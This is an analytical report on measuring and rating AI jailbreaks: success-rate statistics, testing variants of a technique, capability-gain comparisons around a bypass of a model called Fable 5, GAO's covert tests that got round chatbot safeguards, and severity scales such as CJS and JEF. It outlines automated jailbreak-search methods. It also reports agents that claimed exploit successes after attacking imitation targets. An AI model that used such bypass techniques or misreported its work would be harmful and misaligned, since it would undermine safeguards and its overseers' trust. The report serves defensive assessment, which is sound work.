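Two attack success rates can differ because the testers counted different things. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that reported 89% for its own method and 31% for an established one. The 89% came from generating 392 answers to each request and judging the most promising, while the 31% came from generating just one. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

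A single contest can also produce several success rates, so a developer could truthfully quote the lowest and a critic the highest. In Gray Swan's challenge of 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models. Only 2.8% of attempts succeeded, but 1,179 people (26%) succeeded at least once. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

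The choice of requests matters just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests about politics that one well-known test treats as prohibited. They judged that answering only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A high score on such a test mostly shows that the model answers acceptable questions.

An official who receives a figure such as "works 60% of the time" should ask for the number of requests, the number of attempts per request, the rule for counting a success, and the grader. If two organisations report different rates, they can settle much of the dispute by exchanging their raw answers and grading them the same way.

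### Testing the technique and not only the wording

A developer that blocks the exact prompt in a report has fixed only one example. An attacker may get the same result by rephrasing the prompt, translating it or applying it to another request. Kaur's basic requirements for any safety test include robustness beyond the particular prompts in it.

Assessors can look for variants by changing one feature at a time:

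1. **The request.** Keep the technique and ask for something else in the same subject, then in another subject. This shows whether the bypass is narrow or universal.
2. **The wording.** Rephrase the technique, translate it, and make it longer or shorter.
3. **The setting.** Try it in a long conversation, in a coding tool or on another of the developer's models.
4. **The combination.** Add other known techniques, because a fix may stop each one separately but not together.

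FAR.AI automated much of this work for its comparison of four models. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, wrote software that recombined them, and then tested several hundred thousand prompts (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The developer of a hosted model could run the same kind of search around a newly reported technique.

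Variants also help test a fix, but only if the people who built it haven't seen all of them. If engineers train a classifier on 500 variants and then test it on the same 500, it may do well only because it has learned them. Someone else should keep a separate set for the test. *RADE* (2026) recommends two sets for every update to a system: a permanent one that shows whether old problems have returned, and a fresh one with different kinds of requests.

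*RADE* also proposes a measure of what an update has changed, which is the share of requests that get a different type of outcome, such as an answer instead of a refusal:

D = P(old outcome ≠ new outcome)

After a fix, *D* should be high for the jailbreak's variants and close to zero for ordinary requests. A high value for harmless coding questions would be an early sign of the kind of overblocking that followed the Fable 5 repair. But *D* can't detect when the model still answers and the answer has become more dangerous, so someone still has to read the answers.

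Repeating one prompt can't replace testing variants of it. If 299 attempts with the original prompt all fail, the assessor can rule out a success rate of 1% or more, but only for that prompt. If 20 variants are each tried once and all fail, the assessor can rule out a success rate of 14% or more across variants, provided the 20 are a random sample of what attackers would try. Nobody can guarantee that, because a skilled attacker looks for variants the testers missed.

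Anthropic says its Fable 5 repair blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time, a figure that deserves the same caution. If nearly 1% of attempts still got through, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have an almost 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Monitoring might stop the attacker sooner, so the developer should report how many attempts an account can make before someone intervenes.

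### What AI agents can reproduce

Reproducing a software flaw used to take experts many hours. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) cites a project in which 43 specialists spent over 3,600 hours on 368 Linux flaws, or nearly ten hours per flaw. Ullah's team built CVE-GENIE, a group of AI agents that starts with a public catalogue entry, rebuilds the faulty program, writes an exploit and checks that it works.

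TAILOR, described in *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), does the same job but handles web applications separately. Its test set included 79 flaws that CVE-GENIE had failed to reproduce. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), agents were given the easier CyberGym task, in which they receive the program's source code and a description of the flaw. The task in *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is much harder. Agents get only a catalogue number for a flaw in a device such as a router, and have to find the device's software and make it run.

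| Test | Result | Average cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-GENIE | 428 of 841 flaws (51%) | $2.77 |
| TAILOR | 112 of 200 flaws (56%) | $2.79 |
| CyberGym, with NVIDIA's agent and GPT-5.5 | 86.8% | – |
| ReproBench, five models on 30 flaws | 8 of 150 model-and-flaw pairs (5.3%) | – |

Agents are cheap and fairly reliable when someone has prepared the program for them, and much worse when they have to set up its environment themselves. Of TAILOR's 88 failures, 52 occurred during software setup. The results also go out of date quickly, since TAILOR mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges on real systems, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones.

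Speed is no longer a big obstacle for well-prepared tasks. On Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which tests finding and patching security bugs, the leading system in early November scored 80.36%, averaging $3.66 and just under 14 minutes per test. GPT-6 Sol scored 77.98%, averaging $1.34 and about 12 minutes.

An agent's claim of success needs checking. When ReproBench's agents couldn't run the real device software, they often built an imitation and attacked that instead. This happened in 45.3% of all runs. In *ExploitGym* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 captured 36 hidden strings that prove a break-in, but used the intended flaw in only 15 of those cases. Independent replays of TAILOR's results confirmed 36 of 51 claimed effects. NVIDIA's agent resubmits each accepted input a few times to guard against crashes that happen by chance.

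These benchmarks cover software and don't measure how often an agent can reproduce a reported jailbreak. Much of that job is easier than it is for software, because the developer already has the model running and doesn't need to rebuild it. An agent can replay a conversation hundreds of times, record the settings, generate variants, grade the answers and flag those a person should read. If each answer takes a minute and the service accepts 20 requests at once, 299 attempts take about 15 minutes. A bypass that only appears during a long autonomous task could take hours per attempt.

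FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using its software could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain for $24, and one that works in every subject it tested for $58. It found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Experts who adapted their attacks found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in some models.

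An agent trying to reproduce a jailbreak might test another version of the model if it can't reach the reported one, or remove a difficult part of the request, and still report success. The assessor should insist on complete transcripts and check them against the developer's logs before passing the result to anyone with the power to withdraw the model.

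## Measuring what a bypass adds to an attacker's means

A bypass that works every time may still give an attacker nothing new. To measure what it adds, an assessor gives the same task to the bypassed model, to weaker public models without a bypass, and to ordinary tools such as search engines and security scanners. The capability gain is how much more the bypassed model achieves than these alternatives. Anthropic relied on this comparison when it called the Amazon finding minor, and many disputes about severity depend on whether the comparison was fair.

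In its simplest form, capability gain is a difference between two success rates:

G = S(bypassed model) − S(best alternative)

Here *S* is the share of tasks completed. If the bypassed model completes 60% of the tasks and the best alternative completes 40%, the gain is 20 percentage points.

### How to make the comparison

1. **Define the task.** The assessor writes down who the attacker is, what they start with and what counts as success. The attacker's skill matters because the same answer can help a novice a great deal and an expert not at all. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives two examples of such scenarios: help with known chemical weapons for people of low or moderate skill, and help with new biological weapons for highly skilled people.
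2. **Choose the baselines.** These are the things the attacker could use instead. Besides public AI models, Anthropic lists scanners, public exploit frameworks and fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it crashes. If a weaker model refuses the task, the assessor should record a failure and then try again with any bypass that is already public, since an attacker would do the same.
3. **Give each one equal effort.** Every model needs the same number of attempts, the same time and the same supporting software. The consultancy Booz Allen reports that an attack harness, software that connects a model to tools and memory, can "dramatically amplify" its hacking ability. Hints matter too. A tester who already knows where a flaw is can make the task much easier by showing a weak model only the faulty lines.
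4. **Grade the results blind.** Someone removes the models' names and shuffles the answers, so that the grader can't favour one side.
5. **State the uncertainty.** Suppose the 60% and 40% above come from 40 tasks each. Treating the two sets of results as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −1 to 41 points, so the test can't exclude a gain of zero. With 400 tasks it runs from 13 to 27 points.

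### What Anthropic tested after the Amazon report

Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to find flaws in sample programs and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic made its first comparison by the evening of the shutdown, 12 June 2026. It said that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass, but named only OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On 30 June Anthropic named eight models, all less capable than Fable 5:

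| Model | Found the same flaws | Produced the same exploit demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not stated | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | Not stated | Yes |

Anthropic wrote that "many" weaker models could find the flaws and gave the first three as examples, so the other five may have found them too. Every model it tested produced the exploit demonstration, even Haiku 4.5, which belongs to the smallest and cheapest line of Claude models. An attacker therefore hardly needed to get past Fable 5's safeguards to obtain the demonstration.

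The announcement omits most of what another laboratory would need to repeat the work, including the prompts, number of attempts, success rates and grading method. It also omits whether the weaker models received hints or needed a bypass to write the exploit. It includes no mention of ordinary tools, although a scanner might have found some of the publicly catalogued flaws.

The missing numbers matter because Anthropic reported what the other models "could" do. Suppose a weak model finds a flaw on 5% of attempts. A tester who tries 60 times has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and can then truthfully say that the model could find the flaw, even if Fable 5 finds it every time. The same claim can also hide a difference in false alarms. Two models might both find the real flaw, but if one lists it among two suspected flaws and the other among 50, an attacker using the second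 has far more checking to do.

Anthropic also had much to gain from a result of zero, since its product was offline. It chose the baselines, and five of the eight are its own models. But Amazon had chosen the tasks, so Anthropic could not pick easy ones, and Amazon was one of the partners that reviewed the evidence with it. A false claim would also have been risky, because anyone can test the baseline models.

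### CAISI's tests and the search for an independent repetition

CAISI tested how hard it is to get past the old and new safeguards, whereas the comparison tests measured what an attacker gains by doing so. CAISI's verdict on the safeguards was favourable, but it is public only in Anthropic's words. Anthropic doesn't say that CAISI repeated the comparison tests on the eight models.

The open letter from security professionals is the nearest thing to an independent repetition. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the signatories wrote that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Kimi could reproduce the findings. The article cites no test data, and most signatories had not seen Amazon's tasks. Their claim is plausible because they knew from daily work what these models can do, but it isn't a measurement.

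The letter's signatories also went further than Anthropic, writing that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at this than any other model. If the signatories are right, no bypass of Fable 5 could add much. But a bypass that released the model's full ability would add a lot if Anthropic is right, so it matters whether Amazon's bypass released it.

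According to Kahn, Katie Moussouris, who read the report, found the bypass easy but thought Fable 5's usefulness to defenders outweighed the risk. That could be true even if the bypass made attackers somewhat more capable. Capability gain doesn't include what defenders would lose if a model were withdrawn, so a government considering withdrawal has to count that loss separately.

Amazon's researchers may already hold better evidence. Luta Security, Moussouris's company, says they gave the same code to Fable 5, Mythos and Opus. Mythos shows roughly what Fable 5 could do with few safeguards, and Opus is a weaker baseline. If the bypassed Fable 5 performed like Opus, the bypass unlocked little. If it performed like Mythos on tasks that Opus failed, the bypass unlocked the capabilities the safeguards were meant to withhold. Amazon has not published the scores.

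### Were the tasks hard enough?

A test can't distinguish two models if both can complete every task. The known and planted flaws Amazon used showed that the model would do something it had refused to do, but equal scores on easy flaws are weak evidence that the models would score equally on hard ones.

The best argument for the officials who took the report seriously is that they were less worried about the flaws in it than about what else the technique might get the model to do. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* says that Fable could present national security risks large enough to justify intervention if people can easily jailbreak its safeguards.

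Anthropic replies that the technique reached only the safety margin and exposed no ability unique to Mythos. A direct test would be to use the technique on Fable 5 and have it look for flaws that Mythos 5 can find but weaker public models can't. If Fable 5 found none of them after many attempts, Anthropic's reply would be well supported. Anthropic may have run such a test, but its announcement includes only the conclusion.

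The published evidence therefore supports only the claim that a weaker model could have given an attacker what Amazon got. That was enough to show that the reported outputs were not an emergency, but not that the technique was harmless.

Choosing tasks after seeing the results can also exaggerate the danger of a bypass. A critic can run a bypassed model on 200 tasks, find one that it happened to complete and the baselines did not, and present it as proof of a dangerous gain. Assessors could prevent both problems by keeping a secret set of tasks, sorted by difficulty, with the scores of current public models already recorded. When a report arrived, they would only have to run the bypassed model. CAISI is a natural choice to keep the set, and Anthropic has promised the government early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards.

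### When the baseline is itself dangerous

A gain of zero means that a bypassed model is no worse than what attackers already have, which may still be dangerous. Booz Allen tested 18 models and found only one that could carry out every stage of a cyberattack by itself. It added that "this is not the threshold for danger", because many of the others can already find flaws, write exploits and break into systems.

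Comparing each new model with the latest public ones also lets risk build up, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose a developer accepts any release that raises attackers' success rate by less than five percentage points, and each new model raises it by four. Ten releases in a row would pass, and together they would raise the rate by 40 points.

The alternative is a fixed baseline, such as the tools attackers had in 2023. It would show the accumulated rise, but the Forum objects that it could handicap a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. The Forum regards the choice as an open question.

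Assessors can avoid much of this difficulty by reporting both figures and using them for different decisions. The current baseline suits a decision about one bypass, because blocking it leaves attackers with every other model. The fixed baseline suits a decision about what the whole industry may release. An assessor should also note which models in the baseline a government could still remove, since OpenAI can restrict GPT-5.5 but nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.7.

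In the Fable 5 case, the government did not dispute the baseline, since the official who spoke to Axios saw no national security threat in rival models. By that standard, a bypass was tolerable if it gave an attacker only what GPT-5.5 already offered. The disagreement was about whether Amazon's technique gave more.

### Speed, reliability and scale

Asking whether a weaker model can do a task at all misses much of what attackers care about. An attack usually takes several steps, and a failure at any of them can stop it. If each step succeeds with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance of completing *k* steps in a row is rᵏ. For a ten-step attack:

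| Reliability at each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 95% | 60% |
| 80% | 11% |

Both models can do every step. A test of single steps would show a gap of only 15 points between them, but the gap over the whole attack is almost 50 points. This may help explain why Booz Allen found many models that could do parts of an attack but only one that could do all of it.

Speed matters because an attacker has to act before defenders fix the flaw. If an agency patches a flaw within three days, an exploit that takes two weeks to write will be too late, but one that takes two hours can still be used in time. Scale also matters, since a criminal who needs an expert for each victim can attack fewer victims than one who needs only an AI subscription.

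The defence that a model revealed only public information is therefore incomplete. Anthropic used it against another claimed bypass of Fable 5 in June. According to SecurityWeek, the company found that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources, with "no meaningful uplift". This defence is convincing for general information, which anyone can find just as quickly with a search engine, but it would be less convincing if the model had collected scattered facts, corrected them and arranged them into a plan.

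A better test records the success rate for the whole task, the time and cost per success, and how much expert help each model needed. Such a test takes longer than checking whether a weaker model can produce the same output, and a developer with a deadline may have time only for the quick check. The developer should then say that the result shows only whether the weaker model can produce the output, and that the other measures remain unknown.

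### Checking code and checking biology

Cyber findings are comparatively easy to grade because an assessor can run an exploit against an isolated copy of the program and see whether it works. Planted flaws are especially useful because the tester knows where they all are and can count hits and false alarms. Catalogued flaws are also known in advance, but a model may remember them from training.

Nobody can safely test instructions for a biological or chemical weapon by following them to the end. The assessor has to rely on specialists cleared to handle such material, and there are few of them. They can compare the model's answer with published work, look for missing or impossible steps, and perhaps have a laboratory try a harmless substitute for one step, but their conclusion is still a judgment. The Frontier Model Forum notes that estimates of risk from frontier AI are mostly qualitative,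 and that the numbers often come from experts rather than historical data.

| | Cyber | Biological and chemical |
|---|---|---|
| Main check | Run the code in isolation | Specialists read the answer |
| Evidence of success | The program crashes or gives up control | Experts judge that the steps would work |
| Typical mistake | Testing on flaws that are too easy | Overlooking a gap that would stop a novice |
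| Who can repeat it | Most security teams | A few cleared specialists |

An expert with 20 years of laboratory experience may fill a gap in the instructions without noticing, and so rate an answer as usable when a novice would have got stuck. Blind grading helps, in which the assessor mixes the bypassed model's answers with weaker models' answers, textbook passages and answers with deliberate errors, and has two experts grade them separately. If the experts miss the planted errors or can't tell the bypassed model's answers from the textbook, the results may reflect the limits of their grading as well as the quality of the model's answers.

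Wrongly finding that a bypass adds nothing to an attacker's means is also more serious in biology. A company can patch its software after underestimating an exploit, but the Forum notes that the harms covered by its members' frameworks may come without adequate warning and be irreversible. It is therefore reasonable to ask for stronger evidence before dismissing a biological bypass, even though such evidence is harder to get.

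### How GAO checked plans that nobody could carry out

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal policy for Congress, faced this problem when it tested four AI platforms in spring 2026. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) says that staff talked to experts and then chose two scenarios, an attack with explosives and an attack on the power grid. They randomly assigned Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini to the scenarios, two to each. Every platform's safeguards reacted, for example by refusing or suspending the account, but the testers got past them with common techniques. Each platform produced a plan in less than 12 hours.

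GAO could not carry out the plans, so its investigators asked experts which parts they could safely validate, then checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews. They consulted the commander of a big-city fire department's bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). They also visited sites. One plan put roads in the wrong places, and investigators noticed an obstacle at another site, according to Mascaro's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). GAO still judged the plans viable. An attacker could have found the same problems by visiting, so these problems reduce the capability gain but do not remove it.

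Investigators tested each platform only once. Four successes in four tests are strong evidence that such bypasses were not rare. If the platforms were equally vulnerable and the tests independent, the results would exclude a success rate below 47% at 95% confidence. Readers can't tell from these results which platforms were safer, and GAO concealed which platform produced each plan.

The companies' replies show how hard it is to confirm or refute such a finding from outside. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. ABC News reports that GAO redacted the results and shared its findings with the companies on request, so it is unclear what Anthropic was missing. Google said that GAO had tested earlier models. The results may not apply to its current products, but that doesn't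 change what the older models gave the testers.

GAO concedes that the information wasn't new. Its case is that the platforms combined the information into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". That would be a large capability gain, but GAO's summary mentions no control group, such as investigators given the same task and a search engine but no AI. The estimate of weeks or months is plausible but isn't a measurement, and GAO adds that the time can vary with the topic and the user's experience.

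The result also depends on the baseline. Each of the four platforms would seem to add little if the other three were available, because an attacker refused by one could have gone to another. But any of them might have saved weeks for an attacker who would otherwise have worked without AI.

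## Severity scales for AI jailbreaks

Severity scales for AI jailbreaks combine judgments, such as how much capability an attacker gains and how many people can use the technique, into a level that a developer can report to a government. A large capability gain is less alarming when one specialist team holds the technique than when anybody can copy it from a website. CVSS, the usual scale for software, works badly for jailbreaks because it rates how far an attacker can read, alter or disrupt computer systems. Someone who persuades a model to write ransomware does none of that to the developer's servers. A scorer who answers "None" to all three damage questions in CVSS version 3.1 gets 0.0. Another scorer might treat the unwanted answer as a small loss of integrity on a service that requires an ordinary account, which gives 4.3 (medium). Either scorer would give the same score whether the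 jailbreak made the model swear or explain how to sabotage a power station.

Anthropic's alternative is Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anthropic outlined the scale on 30 June 2026, when it announced the return of Fable 5, and published a fuller draft in July. Resilient Cyber reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners are helping to write it.

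### The four axes of CJS

A scorer rates a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what the technique gives an attacker. Ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how quickly it could cause harm.

| Axis | What the scorer asks | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does one successful jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Scanners, public exploit tools or weaker models already offer the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences (4 points) |
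| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or attack types does the technique work? | A single vulnerability (0 points) | Many different targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns the known technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt that works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret (0 points) | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

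According to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, discoverability also has a middle level for techniques that testers can find with ordinary effort.

Two of the axes involve an attacker's skill, and a scorer could easily confuse them. Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in prompting language models. A technique might take a prompting expert a week of trial and error but produce an exploit that few hackers could write. It would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. A prompt that anyone can paste into a chat window to get a textbook attack would get the reverse scores.

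Anthropic counts the attack success rate mainly under ease of weaponization rather than on a separate axis, so a technique that needs many retries scores low on ease of weaponization. If only an expert can tell which answers work, Anthropic lowers the capability gain score instead.

### From four scores to a level

The scorer adds the four scores, and the total determines which of five levels applies: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Mitchell's example of CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks, and the example of CJS-0 is a simple database attack that appears in common tutorials.

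If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, whatever the other axes would have added. In all other cases the total sets a floor. An assessor may use judgement to raise the level but never to lower it. Anthropic lists three possible reasons for raising it:

- One of the outputs is dangerous enough to need a response by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.
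- The developer has no fix in prospect, because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability of the model.
- The jailbreak becomes materially worse in combination with another open problem.

The lack of a fix makes a jailbreak more urgent, but it doesn't increase the harm from any single use. Raising the severity level for this reason mixes urgency with severity.

The draft doesn't say whether an assessor can raise a finding that stopped at zero. For example, a bypass might add nothing alone but be dangerous when combined with a second, unfixed bypass. The zero rule classifies it as informational, but the third reason for raising a level seems intended for this case.

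### Why add the scores?

Adding points is an old way to rate severity in software. Drupal, which makes free software for running websites, has used it since 2014. Drupal's *Security risk levels defined* explains that scorers give each flaw between 0 and 25 points, and that the total determines a label, such as "Moderately Critical" for 10 to 14 points. But Anthropic wants its levels to rise exponentially, and adding points may seem an odd way to achieve that.

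Logarithms explain how this can work. Suppose the danger *H* of a jailbreak is the product of four factors, one for each axis:

H = G × B × W × D

Here *G* is the capability gain, *B* the breadth, *W* the ease of weaponization and *D* the discoverability. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log H = log G + log B + log W + log D

If each axis score is the logarithm of its factor, the sum of the scores is the logarithm of the danger. For example, if each extra point doubled a factor, a jailbreak with 8 points in total would be 2³ = 8 times as dangerous as one with 5. If each level covered three points, moving up one level would multiply the danger by eight.

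The same reasoning supports the zero rule. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing has *G* = 0, so its danger is zero even if everybody knows the technique. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and no number of points on the other axes could make up for that. Anthropic stops the scoring in this case, which gives the same result as multiplying the factors. A zero for breadth means that the technique works on one target, so the factor is one and the scoring can continue.

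### Are the axes separate enough?

The logarithm argument doesn't require the four axes to be statistically independent. The sum would still be right if easy techniques were usually public. But each axis has to measure something the others don't, or the scorer will count the same fact twice.

Anthropic took some care to keep its severity factors from overlapping. Ease of weaponization assumes that the attacker already has the recipe, so the difficulty of finding it counts only under discoverability. Other overlaps remain. Anthropic notes that when an attack takes several steps, a broader technique is more likely to cover all of them. A technique that covers every step also takes the attacker further beyond existing tools, so it may earn points for both breadth and capability gain.

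Conversely, scorers can underrate an unreliable technique by penalizing its unreliability twice. Suppose three-quarters of a model's answers are useless, which makes the technique a quarter as valuable. If each point represents a doubling, the score should fall by two points. But a scorer might take two points off capability gain because an expert has to sort the answers, and another two off ease of weaponization because the attacker has to retry. The score then falls by four points, which makes the technique look one-sixteenth as valuable.

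The sum also assumes that a point is worth the same on every axis. Compare two jailbreaks:

| | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly easy trick that helps novices a little | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Hard-to-use technique with expert-level output | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

Both get the same provisional level, although a government would probably care much more about the second. An assessor can raise the second one's level, but this relies on judgement, which the scale was supposed to make more consistent. Anthropic describes the scale as "logarithmic in spirit", and the qualifier "in spirit" is fair because nobody has shown from real attacks that one more point multiplies the harm by any particular amount.

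### Log4Shell, then and now

Anthropic illustrates the scale with a hypothetical case in which someone jailbreaks a model to find Log4Shell. It scores three versions of the case in an appendix. Two are set in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find the flaw then. The third is set today.

In the 2021 versions, the capability gain is large because an attacker who learned of Log4Shell before anyone else could have taken control of servers around the world. The other axes might add little. The technique scores 0 for breadth if it finds only this flaw, and 0 for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it secret. The total could then badly understate the danger, so an assessor should use the power to raise the level. Anthropic gives an unknown critical flaw in widely used software as an example of an output that requires a response by itself.

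Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero. The scoring stops there, and the finding is CJS-0 even if the technique is public and works on the first attempt. The model's output is the same in all three versions, and only the attacker's alternatives have changed.

A CJS level therefore means little without a date and a list of the tools the assessor compared with the model. A level assigned in early December 2021 could have been out of date within days, once the flaw was public and defenders were scanning for it.

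### The think tank's version and the industry's

The think tank CNAS proposed its own four axes on 26 June 2026, as part of its plan for a standing US government process.

| CNAS axis | Steps, from least to most serious | Closest CJS axis |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | One prompt; many prompts in one subject; many prompts across several subjects | Breadth |
| Depth | A single exchange; a longer conversation; long tasks that the model carries out by itself | None |
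| Unlocks | Harmless or already available material; severe harm that would otherwise be out of reach | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | One sophisticated team; less capable groups that share methods; a published technique; a published prompt | Discoverability, and partly ease of weaponization |

Depth is the most useful addition. A jailbreak that holds through a long autonomous task may let the model carry out much of the attack, rather than giving the attacker a single answer to work from. CJS might reflect this under ease of weaponization, where a jailbreak scores higher if the model does more of the work, but a scorer could miss it. The universality axis is also broader than its CJS counterpart. CJS covers only cyber tasks, so a technique that gets a model to help with both hacking and biological weapons earns no extra points.

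CNAS gives no points or total, so a minister would receive four short judgments instead of one level. This avoids falsely equating the two jailbreaks with 7 points, but it doesn't settle which of two jailbreaks ranks higher when one is more universal and the other more widely known.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading developers, introduced its own CVSS-style rating system. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match the first three CJS axes.

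The resemblance is not surprising. The announcements in Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* show that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft helped set up the Forum, and that Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Four of these companies are also working on CJS, so the Forum's scale is weak evidence that Anthropic chose the right criteria. CNAS's axes are better evidence, because CNAS doesn't develop models and published them before Anthropic's first outline.

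The Frontier Model Forum can offer a severity scale a wider group of users. Its members, which include OpenAI, can already share jailbreaks under the Forum's agreement. A shared severity scale would help the company receiving the warnings decide which to open first. But the Forum has only proposed a scale, and members don't have to use it.

### Scales with a wider scope

OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common web security flaws, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which had reached version 0.8 by summer 2026. According to Resilient Cyber, it includes a numerical score with factors for severity and exploitability, an online calculator, and links to the SSVC decision trees that CISA uses for software. AIVSS covers far more than jailbreaks, including poisoned training data and AI agents that act against their users' wishes, but it concentrates first on agents.

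The founding members include people from NIST, the NSA, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Resilient Cyber describes AIVSS as the most natural place for a shared jailbreak scale, though the Resilient Cyber author is also a founding member. A broad scale that uses one formula for hijacked agents and jailbreaks may fit neither well, because the harm from a hijacked agent depends mostly on what the agent can reach, and the harm from a jailbreak depends mostly on what the user learns.

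0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, takes a more mechanical approach. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework* (JEF) ranks jailbreak techniques on a scale from 0 to 10. According to 0DIN's *Usage Guide*, a program calculates the score from four fractions:

- the share of tested vendors whose models the technique affects
- the share of tested models it affects
- the share of tested subjects on which it works
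- the average quality of the answers, out of 100

Two people who run the same tests should get nearly the same score, which is an advantage. But the fractions depend on which tests are chosen. A technique that works on three vendors' models scores 0.6 for vendors if the tester tried five, and 1.0 if the tester tried only those three.

The quality score is harder to automate. *JADES* (2025), which proposes a method for judging whether a jailbreak succeeded, warns against graders that look for particular words or toxic language. For example, an answer that begins with "sure" may contain nothing useful.

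### Why biology needs a different scale

CJS stops at cyberattacks, and nobody appears to have published an equivalent for biological jailbreaks. Developers grade those with private rubrics. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) deals with a related problem, the point at which a developer must take extra precautions. It distinguishes four kinds of threshold:

| Kind of threshold | What it specifies |
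|---|---|
| Capability | An ability that could pose an unacceptable risk without safeguards |
| Risk | An unacceptable likelihood or severity, in numbers |
| Compute | An amount of computing power, as an early stand-in for ability |
| Outcome | A threat scenario |

A threshold can tell a developer that its model needs strong safeguards. It can't rank two ways around them.

Applying CJS to biology without changes would give misleading results. To score 4 for capability gain, a jailbreak must produce expert-level output or greatly speed up experts. In biology, developers also worry about novices, because a person with little training who could follow a recipe might be dangerous. The breadth axis fits even worse, because a technique that works for only one pathogen looks narrow, but one pathogen could be enough for a catastrophe. A biological scale would need to give more weight to helping novices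 and avoid rating a jailbreak as less severe because it is narrow.

JEF includes modules that score answers about chemical and biological threats. They measure the quality of an answer rather than how much it adds to an attacker's capabilities, so they can't replace the specialists who judge whether a novice could use the answer.

### One finding on four scales

In a hypothetical case, someone posts a prompt on a public forum, and an assessor tries it on ten models from five vendors, asking each for five kinds of attack code. The prompt works every time in a single exchange, and the grader gives every answer full marks. But all the code appears in beginners' tutorials, and weaker models write it without a jailbreak.

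| Scale | How the finding scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CJS | Capability gain is 0, so the scoring stops | CJS-0, informational |
| CNAS | Many prompts in one subject; single exchange; already available material; published prompt | Four judgments, no total |
| JEF | 5 of 5 vendors, 10 of 10 models, 5 of 5 subjects, quality 100 | 10, the maximum |
| CVSS 3.1 | Small loss of integrity; attacker needs an account | 4.3, medium |

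This jailbreak could correctly score ten out of ten on one scale and zero on another, because JEF measures how well a technique works across models and subjects, while CJS measures what an attacker gains. CNAS records both facts and leaves the official to weigh them.

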